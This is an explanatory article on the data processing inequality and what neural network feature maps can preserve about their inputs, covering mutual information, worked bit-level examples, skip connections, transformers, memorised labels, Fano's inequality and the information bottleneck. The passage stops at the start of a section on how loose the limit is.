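# The data processing inequality and learned neural representations: what a feature map can and cannot preserve about its input

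## What does the data processing inequality say about a feature map?

In information theory, the data processing inequality is the theorem that a quantity computed from data alone holds no more information about anything else than the data does. For example, sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that the blur has wiped out.

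A neural network processes data in this sense. It passes an input X, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's outputs are called its activations, or features, T. Since each layer works on the output of the one before, the features at any layer are a function of the original input, T = f(X), called a feature map. Training shapes this function by adjusting the network's weights, and it stays fixed once training ends. The features are usually meant to help predict a target Y, such as the disease behind a scan or the next word of a sentence. The network receives only X, so T can depend on Y only through X.

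*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), a paper on how models represent objects and their properties, writes a network as a sequence of maps, T₁ = g₀(X), T₂ = g₁(T₁), and so on to the last layer. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) points out that one can cut a network at any layer and treat everything before the cut as an encoder and everything after it as a decoder. A theorem about a single feature map therefore applies to the map from the input to any layer.

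### Measuring information

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. The term log₂ (1/p(y)) measures how surprising the value y would be, and entropy is the average surprise, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three fair coins together have 3, and a variable with only one possible value has 0. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, illustrate the unit with a guessing game. A hidden letter is a, b, c or d with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Asking "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?" takes 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average, which is precisely the entropy. In general the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions.

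Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has learned X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/p(y|x)).

The outer sum runs over the values of X and the inner one over the values of Y. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), a set of introductory notes, gives an example with playing cards. The suit of a random card has an entropy of 2 bits. Learning whether the card is red or black leaves two possible suits, so the entropy falls to 1 bit.

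Polyanskiy and Wu prove that an observation never increases uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can. Suppose A equals 1 if at least one of two fair bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Then A is 1 with probability 3/4, and its entropy is about 0.811 bits. Learning that the first bit is 0 raises the entropy of A to 1 bit, because A then equals the second bit. Learning that the first bit is 1 lowers the entropy to 0, because A must then be 1. These two cases are equally likely, so the average entropy after the observation is 0.5 bits, which is below the original 0.811.

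Mutual information is the size of that average drop:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the card's suit and colour it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The measure is symmetric: X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as Y reduces uncertainty about X. This follows from the chain rule for entropy, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), by which the uncertainty about a pair is the uncertainty about one member plus what then remains about the other. Substituting the rule into the definition gives I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where X and Y play the same part. Written out in probabilities, the same quantity is

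I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ].

This form compares the actual joint distribution with the one X and Y would have if they were independent. It also shows why mutual information is never negative, which the theorem depends on. Rioul's *This is IT* gives the short argument, known as Gibbs' inequality. Flipping the fraction inside the logarithm changes the sign of the sum. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of p(x)p(y)/p(x,y), weighted by p(x,y), is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so −I(X;Y) is at most 0. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, so it is a stricter test of dependence than a correlation coefficient, which can be zero for variables that depend on each other.

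One more quantity completes the set. Conditional mutual information measures what X adds about Y for someone who already has T:

I(X;Y|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|T) is the mutual information between X and Y computed separately for each value of T and then averaged, so it cannot be negative. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y). Take two independent fair bits A and B, and let C be their exclusive or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Knowing C alone doesn't help in guessing A, but B and C together determine A, so I(A;C) = 0 while I(A;C|B) = 1 bit. Conditioning can also remove all the information. If T is a copy of X, then I(X;Y|T) = 0, however large I(X;Y) is.

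### The theorem and its proof

The condition of the theorem is that Y, X and T form a Markov chain, Y → X → T. In probabilities,

p(y,x,t) = p(y) p(x|y) p(t|x),

or, equivalently, p(t|x,y) = p(t|x): for anyone who knows X, learning Y as well changes nothing about what to expect of T. The arrows do not stand for cause and effect. Polyanskiy and Wu list several equivalent forms of the condition, one of which is the same chain read backwards, T → X → Y. It makes no difference, then, whether the target produced the input, as a disease produces a shadow on a scan, or somebody looked at the input and wrote down a label afterwards.

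A fixed feature map always meets the condition, because once X = x is given, the features equal f(x) and cannot vary with Y. In real architectures, the condition needs more care when the layer receives something besides X.

The data processing inequality is then:

If Y → X → T, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes a few lines. It asks how much X and T together reveal about Y, and counts the answer in two orders. The total is I(Y;X,T) = H(Y) − H(Y|X,T). Adding and subtracting H(Y|X) splits it into what X gives and what T adds afterwards. Adding and subtracting H(Y|T) splits it the other way round. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, sets out both expansions, which in the letters used here are

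I(Y;X,T) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X)

I(Y;X,T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

By the Markov condition, T adds nothing for someone who has X, so I(T;Y|X) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves

I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y), which was to be proved.

That final equation is more informative than the inequality because it gives the exact loss. The information that the input X carries about the target Y is the sum of what the features T keep, I(T;Y), and what the feature map loses, I(X;Y|T). Equality in the theorem holds exactly when I(X;Y|T) = 0. In that case, the raw input adds no information about Y once the features are known, and statisticians call T sufficient for Y.

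For discrete data, equality holds when all the inputs that can occur and share the same features also give the same probabilities for Y. The feature map then loses no information about Y. An injective map, which never sends two different inputs to the same features, meets this condition for every possible target. A map that merges a great many inputs can also meet it for a particular target. For example, merging a cat photograph with its mirror image loses no information if the target is the species, but it loses a good deal if the target is which way the cat is facing.

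*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) treats the gap I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) as the "coding cost" of a network. I(X;Y) depends only on the data, not on the weights, so training a network to minimise the coding cost is the same as training it to maximise I(T;Y), the mutual information between features and category.

### What happens with depth

In a network whose layers each depend only on the layer before, the chain extends to Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Tₖ, and the theorem applies at every link. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write out the two sequences that result. For the target,

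I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Tₖ;Y).

For the input, the argument is the same with X itself in the place of Y:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Tₖ).

The sequence for the input begins with H(X) because I(X;X) = H(X) for a discrete X, and no variable can carry more information about X than X itself. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plot each layer's information about the input against its information about the target. Neither value can increase from one layer to the next.

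Neither sequence has to decrease. If every layer is injective, all the inequalities are equalities and the last layer contains as much information as the input. Widening a layer can't add information about the input, so a layer that spreads a three-bit input over a thousand activations still contains at most 3 bits about it.

The inequality also applies to systems that read several layers at once. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models that combine vision, language and action, proves that a collection of layers holds exactly as much information about the target as its shallowest layer. The deeper layers are functions of the shallowest one, so they cannot add information, and the collection cannot hold less information than a layer it includes. If reading several layers together improves a prediction, the improvement must come from something other than extra information.

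### An example with three bits

Let the input X consist of three independent fair bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, so that H(X) = 3 bits. The target Y is a noisy copy of the first: it equals X₁ with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. Without any information Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Someone who knows X is unsure only whether the flip happened, and that uncertainty is

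0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits.

So I(X;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and no feature map can produce features with more information than that about this target.

One feature map keeps the first two bits of the input, a second keeps the last two, and a third outputs the AND of the first two bits, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Features T | Information about X | Information about Y | Lost about Y |
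|---|---|---|---|
| First two bits | 2 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Last two bits | 2 | 0 | 0.531 |
| AND of the first two bits | 0.811 | 0.172 | 0.359 |

The two maps that keep a pair of bits each discard one bit of the input. The map that keeps the first two bits preserves all of the input's information about the target Y, because X₁ is the only bit linked to Y. The map that keeps the last two bits drops X₁, so its output is independent of Y.

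When T is the AND of the first two bits, the input determines T, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of T. The AND is 1 with probability 1/4, which gives 0.811 bits. When it is 1, X₁ must be 1, so the remaining uncertainty about Y is the 0.469 bits from the flip. When it is 0, the first two bits are 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability, so X₁ is 1 in one case out of three. Then Y is 1 with probability (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.367, and the uncertainty about it is 0.948 bits. The weighted average is (1/4 × 0.469) + (3/4 × 0.948) ≈ 0.828 bits, so I(T;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.828 = 0.172 bits.

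All of the loss occurs when the output is 0. An output of 1 loses nothing, because every input that produces it has X₁ = 1 and so gives the same probabilities for Y. An output of 0 merges inputs that differ in X₁, and knowing the original bits would reduce the uncertainty about Y from 0.948 to 0.469 bits. The output is 0 three times in four, so the average loss is 0.359 bits. Adding the 0.172 bits that the output preserves gives the 0.531 bits that the input carries about Y.

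How much a feature map keeps about X does not determine how much it keeps about Y. Of the two maps that keep 2 bits of the input, one keeps all the information X has about Y and the other, the last two bits, keeps none. The AND keeps less than half as much about the input as the last two bits do, but it predicts Y better. Keeping only X₁ would preserve the full 0.531 bits about Y with just 1 bit about the input. The theorem guarantees only that I(T;Y) is at most the smaller of I(X;Y) and I(X;T). For the last two bits, that bound is 0.531 bits, but the true value is 0.

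### What the theorem leaves out

Mutual information depends on the probabilities of values, not on the values themselves. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives this as the reason the inequality holds, because renaming values one-to-one changes no term in the formula and merging them cannot raise the total. For the same reason, the theorem does not account for geometry, that is, which features lie close together and which lie far apart.

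In the three-bit example, we can replace the features (X₁, X₂) with (X₁ XOR X₂, X₂), where XOR is the exclusive or. The map between the two pairs is one-to-one, so the new features also hold 2 bits about X and 0.531 bits about Y. But each new feature alone is independent of Y. X₁ could be read directly from the original pair, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the new features recovers it in all four cases. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby show more generally that, for a deterministic rule, randomly shuffling the inputs leaves the mutual information unchanged, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one.

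The data processing inequality does not account for how hard information is to extract. Encryption with a fixed key is one-to-one, so an encrypted image holds as much information about its subject as the original does, although no practical program could name the subject from it. The theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, but processing can greatly help real readers, whose computing power is limited. This also explains an apparent violation in *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction* (2026), where rough estimates of the information about the label could rise from one layer to the next. Since the true quantity cannot increase in a network of that kind, the paper attributes the rises to label-related structure becoming more accessible to the classifier.

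The theorem also does not depend on the number of training examples. Every term in it is an average over the true probabilities p(x,y), which a learner has to estimate from a sample. A learner who assumes nothing and sees all three bits must estimate the probability of Y = 1 separately for eight possible inputs, while one who sees only X₁ must estimate it for two. Forty examples give about five per case for the full input and about twenty per case for the single bit. Both inputs hold 0.531 bits about the target, but the learner who has only X₁ will usually get better estimates.

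The same gap between true probabilities and samples makes the mutual information in the theorem hard to measure. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, estimating mutual information requires a reasonably good estimate of the whole joint distribution, which is seldom available, and a very small value is hard to tell from zero. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used an artificial task with only 4,096 equally likely inputs, which can all be listed, unlike all possible photographs or texts.

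## When do a network's layers meet the inequality's condition?

If each layer of a network takes input only from the layer before it, the network meets the condition Y → X → T at every depth. Many networks also have random noise, skip connections or attention between words, and all trained networks have weights fitted to data. In these cases, whether the condition holds depends on what one counts as X and T.

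### Random noise

During training, dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The features are T = f(X, N), where N represents the random choices. If N is independent of the pair (X, Y), the chain still holds, because for a given input x the features f(x, N) vary only with N, and N has the same distribution whatever the target is. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* therefore allows T to be a random transformation of X, and uses H(T|X) to measure the noise the transformation adds.

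Noise linked to the target breaks the chain. In the three-bit example, the target Y was the first bit, X₁, flipped with probability 0.1, and I(X;Y) was 0.531 bits. Suppose a layer's output T is also X₁ flipped with probability 0.1. If the layer's flips are independent of those that produced Y, T differs from Y with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and I(T;Y) is about 0.32 bits. If the layer used the same flips, T would equal Y and I(T;Y) would be 1 bit, which exceeds I(X;Y). The joint distribution of X and T is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart without looking at Y.

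### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's output past the next few layers to a later one. U-Nets, which mark out regions of an image, have several. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, trained a 23-layer U-Net to find cell nuclei in microscope images. Its skip connections ran from layer 1 to 20, 3 to 17, 5 to 14 and 7 to 11. Early in training, the estimated information about both the input and the target rose at the four layers where the skipped data arrived. Lee and Bajić conclude that the inequality does not hold at these layers.

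However, only one link of the chain fails. Layer 20 depends on layer 1 as well as layer 19, so X → T₁₉ → T₂₀ is not a Markov chain, and layer 20 can hold information that layer 19 lacks. The chain holds again if T₁₉ is defined as everything passed forward at that depth, including the copy of layer 1's output sent to layer 20. Either way, Y → X → T₂₀ holds because layer 20 is a function of the image, so layer 20 can hold more information about the target than layer 19 does, but no more than the image does.

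The estimates were useful for design. After about 1,000 passes through the training data, layer 17 had already reached the maximum of about 3 bits of information about the target, which suggested that the connection into layer 20 could add no more. A U-Net without that connection did as well as the original. One without the top two connections matched the original after about 8,000 passes, and one without the top three still had not matched it after 10,000.

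*D2RL* (2020), a reinforcement learning paper, feeds the original input into later layers again, so the features T include a copy of X. This makes I(T;Y) equal to I(X;Y), the most the inequality allows. The paper describes this as overcoming the inequality, but the inequality still holds.

Residual connections, which most large networks now use, add a block's input to its output: Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + g(Tₖ). Tₖ₊₁ depends only on Tₖ, so the successive representations form an exact Markov chain. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes only an approximate chain, on the grounds that residual connections couple each layer to all its predecessors. But earlier layers affect later ones only through the running total Tₖ, so the approximation is necessary only if T leaves out part of that total.

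### Positions in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations at each token's position. At first, each vector depends only on its own token and that token's place in the text. Attention then moves information between positions. According to *Sightline* (2026), no other operation in a standard transformer does this, although some hybrid models have state-space layers that also do.

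The vectors at a single position therefore do not form a chain from layer to layer. If a prompt consists of two independent fair bits, the vector at the second position starts with only the second bit, so it holds 1 bit of information about the prompt. If attention then copies in the first bit, the vector holds 2. Similarly, the last-token state (the vector at the final position) starts with one token's embedding and can end up identifying the whole prompt. A theorem shows that it does so under certain conditions. This does not violate the inequality, because X was the whole prompt from the start and the state never holds more than H(X).

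Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words. They estimated how much the vector at a position reveals about the token there by sorting the vectors for millions of common tokens into 10,000 clusters at each layer. The estimate fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. As they point out, information about the token could not increase from one layer to the next if all positions were considered together, so the recovered information probably came from other positions.

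A single position can hold much less information about the input than all positions together. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* tested an image model, DINOv2-Large, on pictures of coloured shapes. Which shapes appeared in which colours amounted to 39.9 bits of information. The vector that summarises the image held about 19.4 bits, and the vectors for all the patches together held about 36.8. The last two figures are estimates from probes, small models trained to read a property from features, so the true values could be higher.

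A transformer's layers form a chain if each layer is taken to include the vectors at all its positions. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard transformer's prediction is a function of the vectors at all positions in any one layer. They also ran a small language model on two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other for the language spoken in France, and replaced the second prompt's vectors at one layer with the first's. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as for the first prompt. The architecture all but guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the proof doesn't overlook another route from the input to the prediction.

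Qasim and colleagues found an exception in Gemma 3-4B. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and the calculation also uses each token's place in the window. When they recomputed the attention data from the vectors alone, accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, close to chance. For these layers, T also has to include the information about the window.

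X must also include all the input that the features depend on. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) put a secret code in a long text and let five language models keep stored attention data for only the latest 512 positions. After the data for the code's own positions had been dropped, Mistral 7B still picked the right code out of four 97% of the time, and Muse Glimmer 30B always did. Two small Qwen models scored 32% and 47%. When the models instead recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens, average accuracy was about 24%, roughly chance, as soon as the code had left the window. The successful models had copied information about the code to later positions while it was still available. The chain therefore holds if X is the whole text, but not if X is only the last 512 tokens, because the features then contain information that X lacks.

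### Weights and memorised labels

Training sets the weights using labelled examples, so the weights can carry information about those labels. The features T depend on both the input X and the weights W, so T = f(X, W). Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, therefore state the Markov chain through a network's layers only for given weights.

For a test example drawn independently of the training data, the weights W are independent of both X and Y, so the chain holds, as it does with dropout noise. For a training example the chain can fail, because the label Y helped to determine W.

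Suppose someone labels each training image 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin. The image X is then independent of the label Y, so I(X;Y) = 0. But a large enough network can memorise the labels, so that its output T on each training image equals the label and I(T;Y) = 1 bit. The proof of the inequality requires I(T;Y|X) to be 0, and here it is 1 bit. The correct chain for a training example is Y → (X, W) → T, where W is the network's weights, and it gives the upper bound I(X,W;Y). This bound is also 1 bit, because the image and the weights together determine the label. On new images with new coin flips, the output matches the label only half the time, and I(T;Y) = 0.

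The conflict also disappears if we treat the finished training set as the whole population. Suppose it contains four different images with the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Anyone who knows this list can look up the label from the image, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. It is 0 for an observer who knows that the coin was fair but not how it landed. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) emphasises that the inequality is about variables with a specified joint distribution. Both sides must therefore use the same distribution.

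Real networks can memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, where guessing would score 10%. With the true labels, the same network scored up to 89% on the test images.

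I(X;Y) is 0 only if the labels are completely random. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that if each image's label must differ from its true one, the image still carries some information about the label, because it rules out one class. With ten equally common classes that can be recognised from the images, this information is log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits.

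Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, work out how much the weights must hold. Let **x** and **y** be all the training inputs and their n labels. If there are two possible labels, the training error rate r satisfies

H(r) ≥ H(Y|X) − I(W;**y**|**x**)/n,

where H(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. For coin-flip labels H(Y|X) = 1, so a network that makes no training errors needs at least one bit per label in its weights. With half a bit per label, it must get at least 11% of them wrong.

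Networks usually have room to memorise their training labels. A random choice among ten classes has an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images amount to about 166,000 bits. The classifier that memorised them had about 1.65 million parameters, so it needed to store about 0.1 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style language models on random strings and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers. Both figures are well above 0.1. Anyone who wants to know what a layer reveals about the labels of new inputs should therefore measure it on examples that the network did not train on.

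### Learned knowledge and new inputs

A trained model seems to add knowledge that is not in its prompt. For example, a language model can complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra".

I(X;Y) already accounts for this knowledge, because it measures the reduction in uncertainty for an observer who knows the joint distribution p(x,y) and therefore how such sentences continue. If prompts ask for the capitals of 16 countries, all equally often, the observer has 4 bits of uncertainty about the answer before seeing the prompt, and the prompt removes all of it. So I(X;Y) = 4 bits, even though no prompt contains its answer. The output of a model that has learned no geography might hold 0 bits about the right answer. Learning can raise this to at most 4 bits, the amount a perfect model's output would hold. The same limit applies to a preprocessor trained on extra data.

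Morris and colleagues distinguish what a model has learned about the process that generates its data from what it has memorised about particular examples. Knowledge of the process is knowledge of p(x,y), which I(X;Y) includes. Memorised examples can add to I(X;Y) only if their contents are uncertain under the distribution, as the coin flips are.

Retrieval and tool calls can raise the limit because they add new inputs. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for today's weather in Vienna. Without outside access, the model can only invent an answer or decline. If it calls a weather service, the reply R joins the context, and the features depend on both X and R. The limit is now

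I(X,R;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(R;Y|X),

where the last term is what the reply adds about the target for someone who already has the prompt.

Some tools add no information in this sense. A calculator's output is a function of the sum in the prompt, although using it may prevent a mistake. Whether an image tool adds information depends on what counts as X. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) reran image tools on the reduced version of a picture that the model's encoder receives. For some questions, the reduced version still gave the tool the evidence it needed. For others, the encoder had discarded that evidence, and the tool helped by going back to the original. In those cases, the tool adds information if X is the encoded picture, but not if X is the original.

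Text that a model writes for itself or for other models adds no information about the answer beyond the context, if the weights are fixed and no outside data comes in. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to teams of language models. If Y is the answer, C the full context and M the messages that the models derive from it, then Y → C → M is a chain, even if the wording of the messages is partly random. An ideal reader of C can therefore do at least as well as any reader of M. Real models use long contexts less well than an ideal reader would. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a language model reconcile ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. At every length, splitting the work among several copies that passed on summaries gave better results than using a single copy.

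## What does the inequality rule out when features are used for prediction?

The uncertainty about a target that remains after reading a layer's features has two parts:

H(Y|T) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|T).

This is the loss equation from the proof of the inequality, rewritten with entropies. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the input is known, such as the 0.469 bits from the random flip in the three-bit example. I(X;Y|T) is the information about Y that the feature map loses. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* describes the first as a lack of information in the input and the second as a loss in processing. A better network can reduce only the processing loss, because reducing the lack of information requires a better input, such as a sharper scan.

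### Merging inputs

A feature map loses information about Y when it merges inputs for which Y has different probabilities. Suppose a scanner produces two kinds of scan equally often, and 90% of patients with the first kind have a certain disease, compared with 60% of patients with the second. If a layer maps both kinds to the same features, a prediction from those features can only use the average probability, 75%. Uncertainty about the disease is 0.469 bits for the first kind of scan and 0.971 bits for the second, an average of 0.720 bits. Given only the features, it is 0.811 bits, so the layer loses 0.091 bits of information about the disease.

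In general the loss is

I(X;Y|T) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y|t) ],

where t = f(x). The inner sum measures how far the target probabilities for one input differ from those for its features. It is zero only if the two agree.

Later layers receive identical features for both kinds of scan, so they cannot treat the two differently. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) point out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that higher layers cannot recover information about Y that one layer has lost, unless a skip connection carries it around that layer.

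### Sufficient features

Features are sufficient for Y when the loss is zero, as it trivially is for the whole input. A much smaller choice is the list of target probabilities,

S(x) = (p(y₁|x), p(y₂|x), …, p(yₖ|x)).

To see that S is sufficient, suppose S(x) = (0.9, 0.1). Every input with this list gives y₁ a probability of 0.9, so knowing which one occurred would not change the prediction. The same reasoning applies to every value of S, so I(X;Y|S) = 0. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) proves for two classes that, given the true class probability, the label is independent of everything else in the input.

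S is also a function of every other sufficient T. If T is sufficient, then p(y|x) = p(y|t) for every input that can occur, so t alone determines the list. Statisticians call features with this property minimal sufficient. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes them as the coarsest partition of the input that keeps all of the input's information about Y. Any further merging would combine inputs with different target probabilities, so, as *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) notes, any irreversible processing of minimal sufficient features loses information about the target.

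In the three-bit example, S is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), depending only on X₁, so X₁ alone is minimal sufficient.

Many classifiers output a probability for each class. If these equalled the true probabilities, the output would be sufficient, no matter how much of the input the network had discarded. The name of the most likely class is usually not sufficient. For example, it is "disease" for both kinds of scan, even though the probability of disease is 90% for one and 60% for the other.

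### From bits to error rates

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Let Ŷ be a guess computed from T, let P be the probability that it is wrong, and let M be the number of classes. Because Y → T → Ŷ is a Markov chain, H(Y|T) is at most H(Y|Ŷ). Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain how to bound H(Y|Ŷ) by resolving the remaining uncertainty in two steps. Asking whether the guess is right settles an uncertainty of H(P), the entropy of an event with probability P. If the guess is wrong, at most M − 1 classes remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. So

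H(Y|T) ≤ H(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

If the classes are equally likely, then H(Y) = log₂ M. Replacing H(P) by its maximum of 1 bit and M − 1 by M gives a simpler but weaker form:

P ≥ 1 − (I(T;Y) + 1) / log₂ M.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely classes and the features hold 8 bits of information about the class. Identifying the class takes log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits. The simple form of Fano's inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − (8 + 1)/9.97, or about 9.7%. Solving the full form numerically raises the minimum to about 13.9%.

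The actual error rate can be far higher than the 13.9% lower bound. A predictor reaches that bound if the features indicate the right class 86.1% of the time and otherwise indicate one of the other 999 at random. Eight binary features that sort the classes into 256 groups of three or four also hold about 8 bits. But a predictor can guess only one class per group, so it can guess at most 256 of the 1,000 classes, and its error rate is at least 74.4%. Fano's inequality can show that a low error rate is impossible, but a large I(T;Y) does not guarantee one.

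Scarlett and Cevher warn that the simple form is useless with two classes, because its lower bound is never above zero. The full form still works, and becomes H(P) ≥ 1 − I(T;Y) when the classes are equally likely. In the three-bit example, any predictor using features that keep all 0.531 bits must have an error rate of at least 10%, which guessing Y = X₁ achieves. For the AND of the first two bits, which keeps 0.172 bits, the lower bound is about 26%, but the best predictor using that feature is wrong 30% of the time.

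### The Bayes error cannot fall

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any predictor could reach if it knew the true probabilities. The best strategy is to name the most likely class each time, so the Bayes error for the input is

1 − Σ p(x) max p(y|x),

where the maximum is over the classes y. Replacing X by T cannot lower it. By the Markov condition, the class probabilities for given features are an average over the inputs that could have produced them:

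p(y|t) = Σ p(x|t) p(y|x).

A predictor that sees only t must name one class for all those inputs. It cannot be right more often than a predictor that picks the best class for each input separately, so

max p(y|t) ≤ Σ p(x|t) max p(y|x).

Averaging both sides over t shows that the best success rate with T is at most the best with X. The argument also covers features with random noise, provided the Markov condition holds. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the two-class version but show that classifiers trained on limited data can gain from processing.

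Losing information does not always raise the Bayes error. For the two kinds of scan, the best guess is "disease" both before and after the merger, and it is wrong for 25% of patients. The 0.091 lost bits matter for other decisions. For example, a clinic that treats only patients whose risk exceeds 80% would treat everyone with the first kind of scan, but nobody if it had only the merged features. Sufficient features avoid this problem for every decision about Y because they preserve the probabilities of Y given the input.

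### New targets and pretrained networks

A feature that is sufficient for one target may be useless for another. In the three-bit example, X₁ is sufficient for Y. If a new target Z is the third bit, the input determines Z, but I(X₁;Z) = 0. Such cases are common. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that if an input has more possible values than a target, some features hold information about the input but none about that target, though these features may have to include random noise.

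Engineers often reuse a pretrained network by freezing its layers and training a new output layer for a new target. If the frozen layers map inputs that the new target distinguishes to the same features, no output layer can separate them, however many new examples it trains on. Turgeman and Tirer observe that training preserves relevant information by penalising wrong predictions of the target labels. This penalty doesn't protect information that only a later task needs. A network trained to name dog breeds may still keep information about a photograph's background, but its training objective doesn't require it to.

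There are two ways to avoid such a loss. The new output layer can take its input from an earlier layer, which has at least as much information about Z as a later one because the inequality holds for every target. Alternatively, retraining the frozen layers changes the feature map, and the new map may keep information the old one discarded.

Features can in principle be reused safely if the new target is a coarser version of the old one. For example, the probability that a photograph shows a terrier is the sum of the probabilities of the terrier breeds, so features that are sufficient for predicting the breed are also sufficient for predicting whether the photograph shows a terrier.

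### The information bottleneck

Sufficiency does not limit how much irrelevant information the features hold. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, puts a price on it. In the form that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, set out, the aim is to choose features, possibly with random noise, that minimise

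I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

One bit of information about the target offsets β bits about the input, so a small β favours discarding information and a large β favours prediction. Since I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|T), and I(X;Y) does not depend on the network, minimising the objective is the same as minimising I(X;T) + βI(X;Y|T), the information kept about the input plus β times the information lost about the target. If no information about Y may be lost, the best solutions are the minimal sufficient features.

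Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the bottleneck as a standard for judging each layer of a neural network. They argued for discarding information because training examples are limited. If the features can take K values and there are M classes, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples is at most on the order of KM/√n. This bound grows with K but does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The argument does not establish whether ordinary training moves networks towards the bottleneck's solutions.

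The information plane plots each feature map as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. In the three-bit example, keeping the first two bits gives the point (2, 0.531), keeping only X₁ gives (1, 0.531), and the AND gives (0.811, 0.172). The frontier is the curve showing the highest I(T;Y) that any features can reach at each value of I(X;T).

Asoodeh and Calmon prove that the frontier starts at zero, is concave, and reaches I(X;Y) by the time I(X;T) equals H(X). Concavity means that each additional bit of information about the input adds at most as much information about the target as the bit before it. The frontier is concave because one can always mix two feature maps by tossing a biased coin to choose which to apply and recording the choice. The mixture's information about the input and its information about the target are then weighted averages of the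 two maps' values, so every point on the line between two attainable points is also attainable.

### How loose is the limit?

The data processing inequality gives two limits on I(T;Y), namely I(X;Y) and I(X;T). The second follows from reading the chain backwards, and its gap has an exact form:

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

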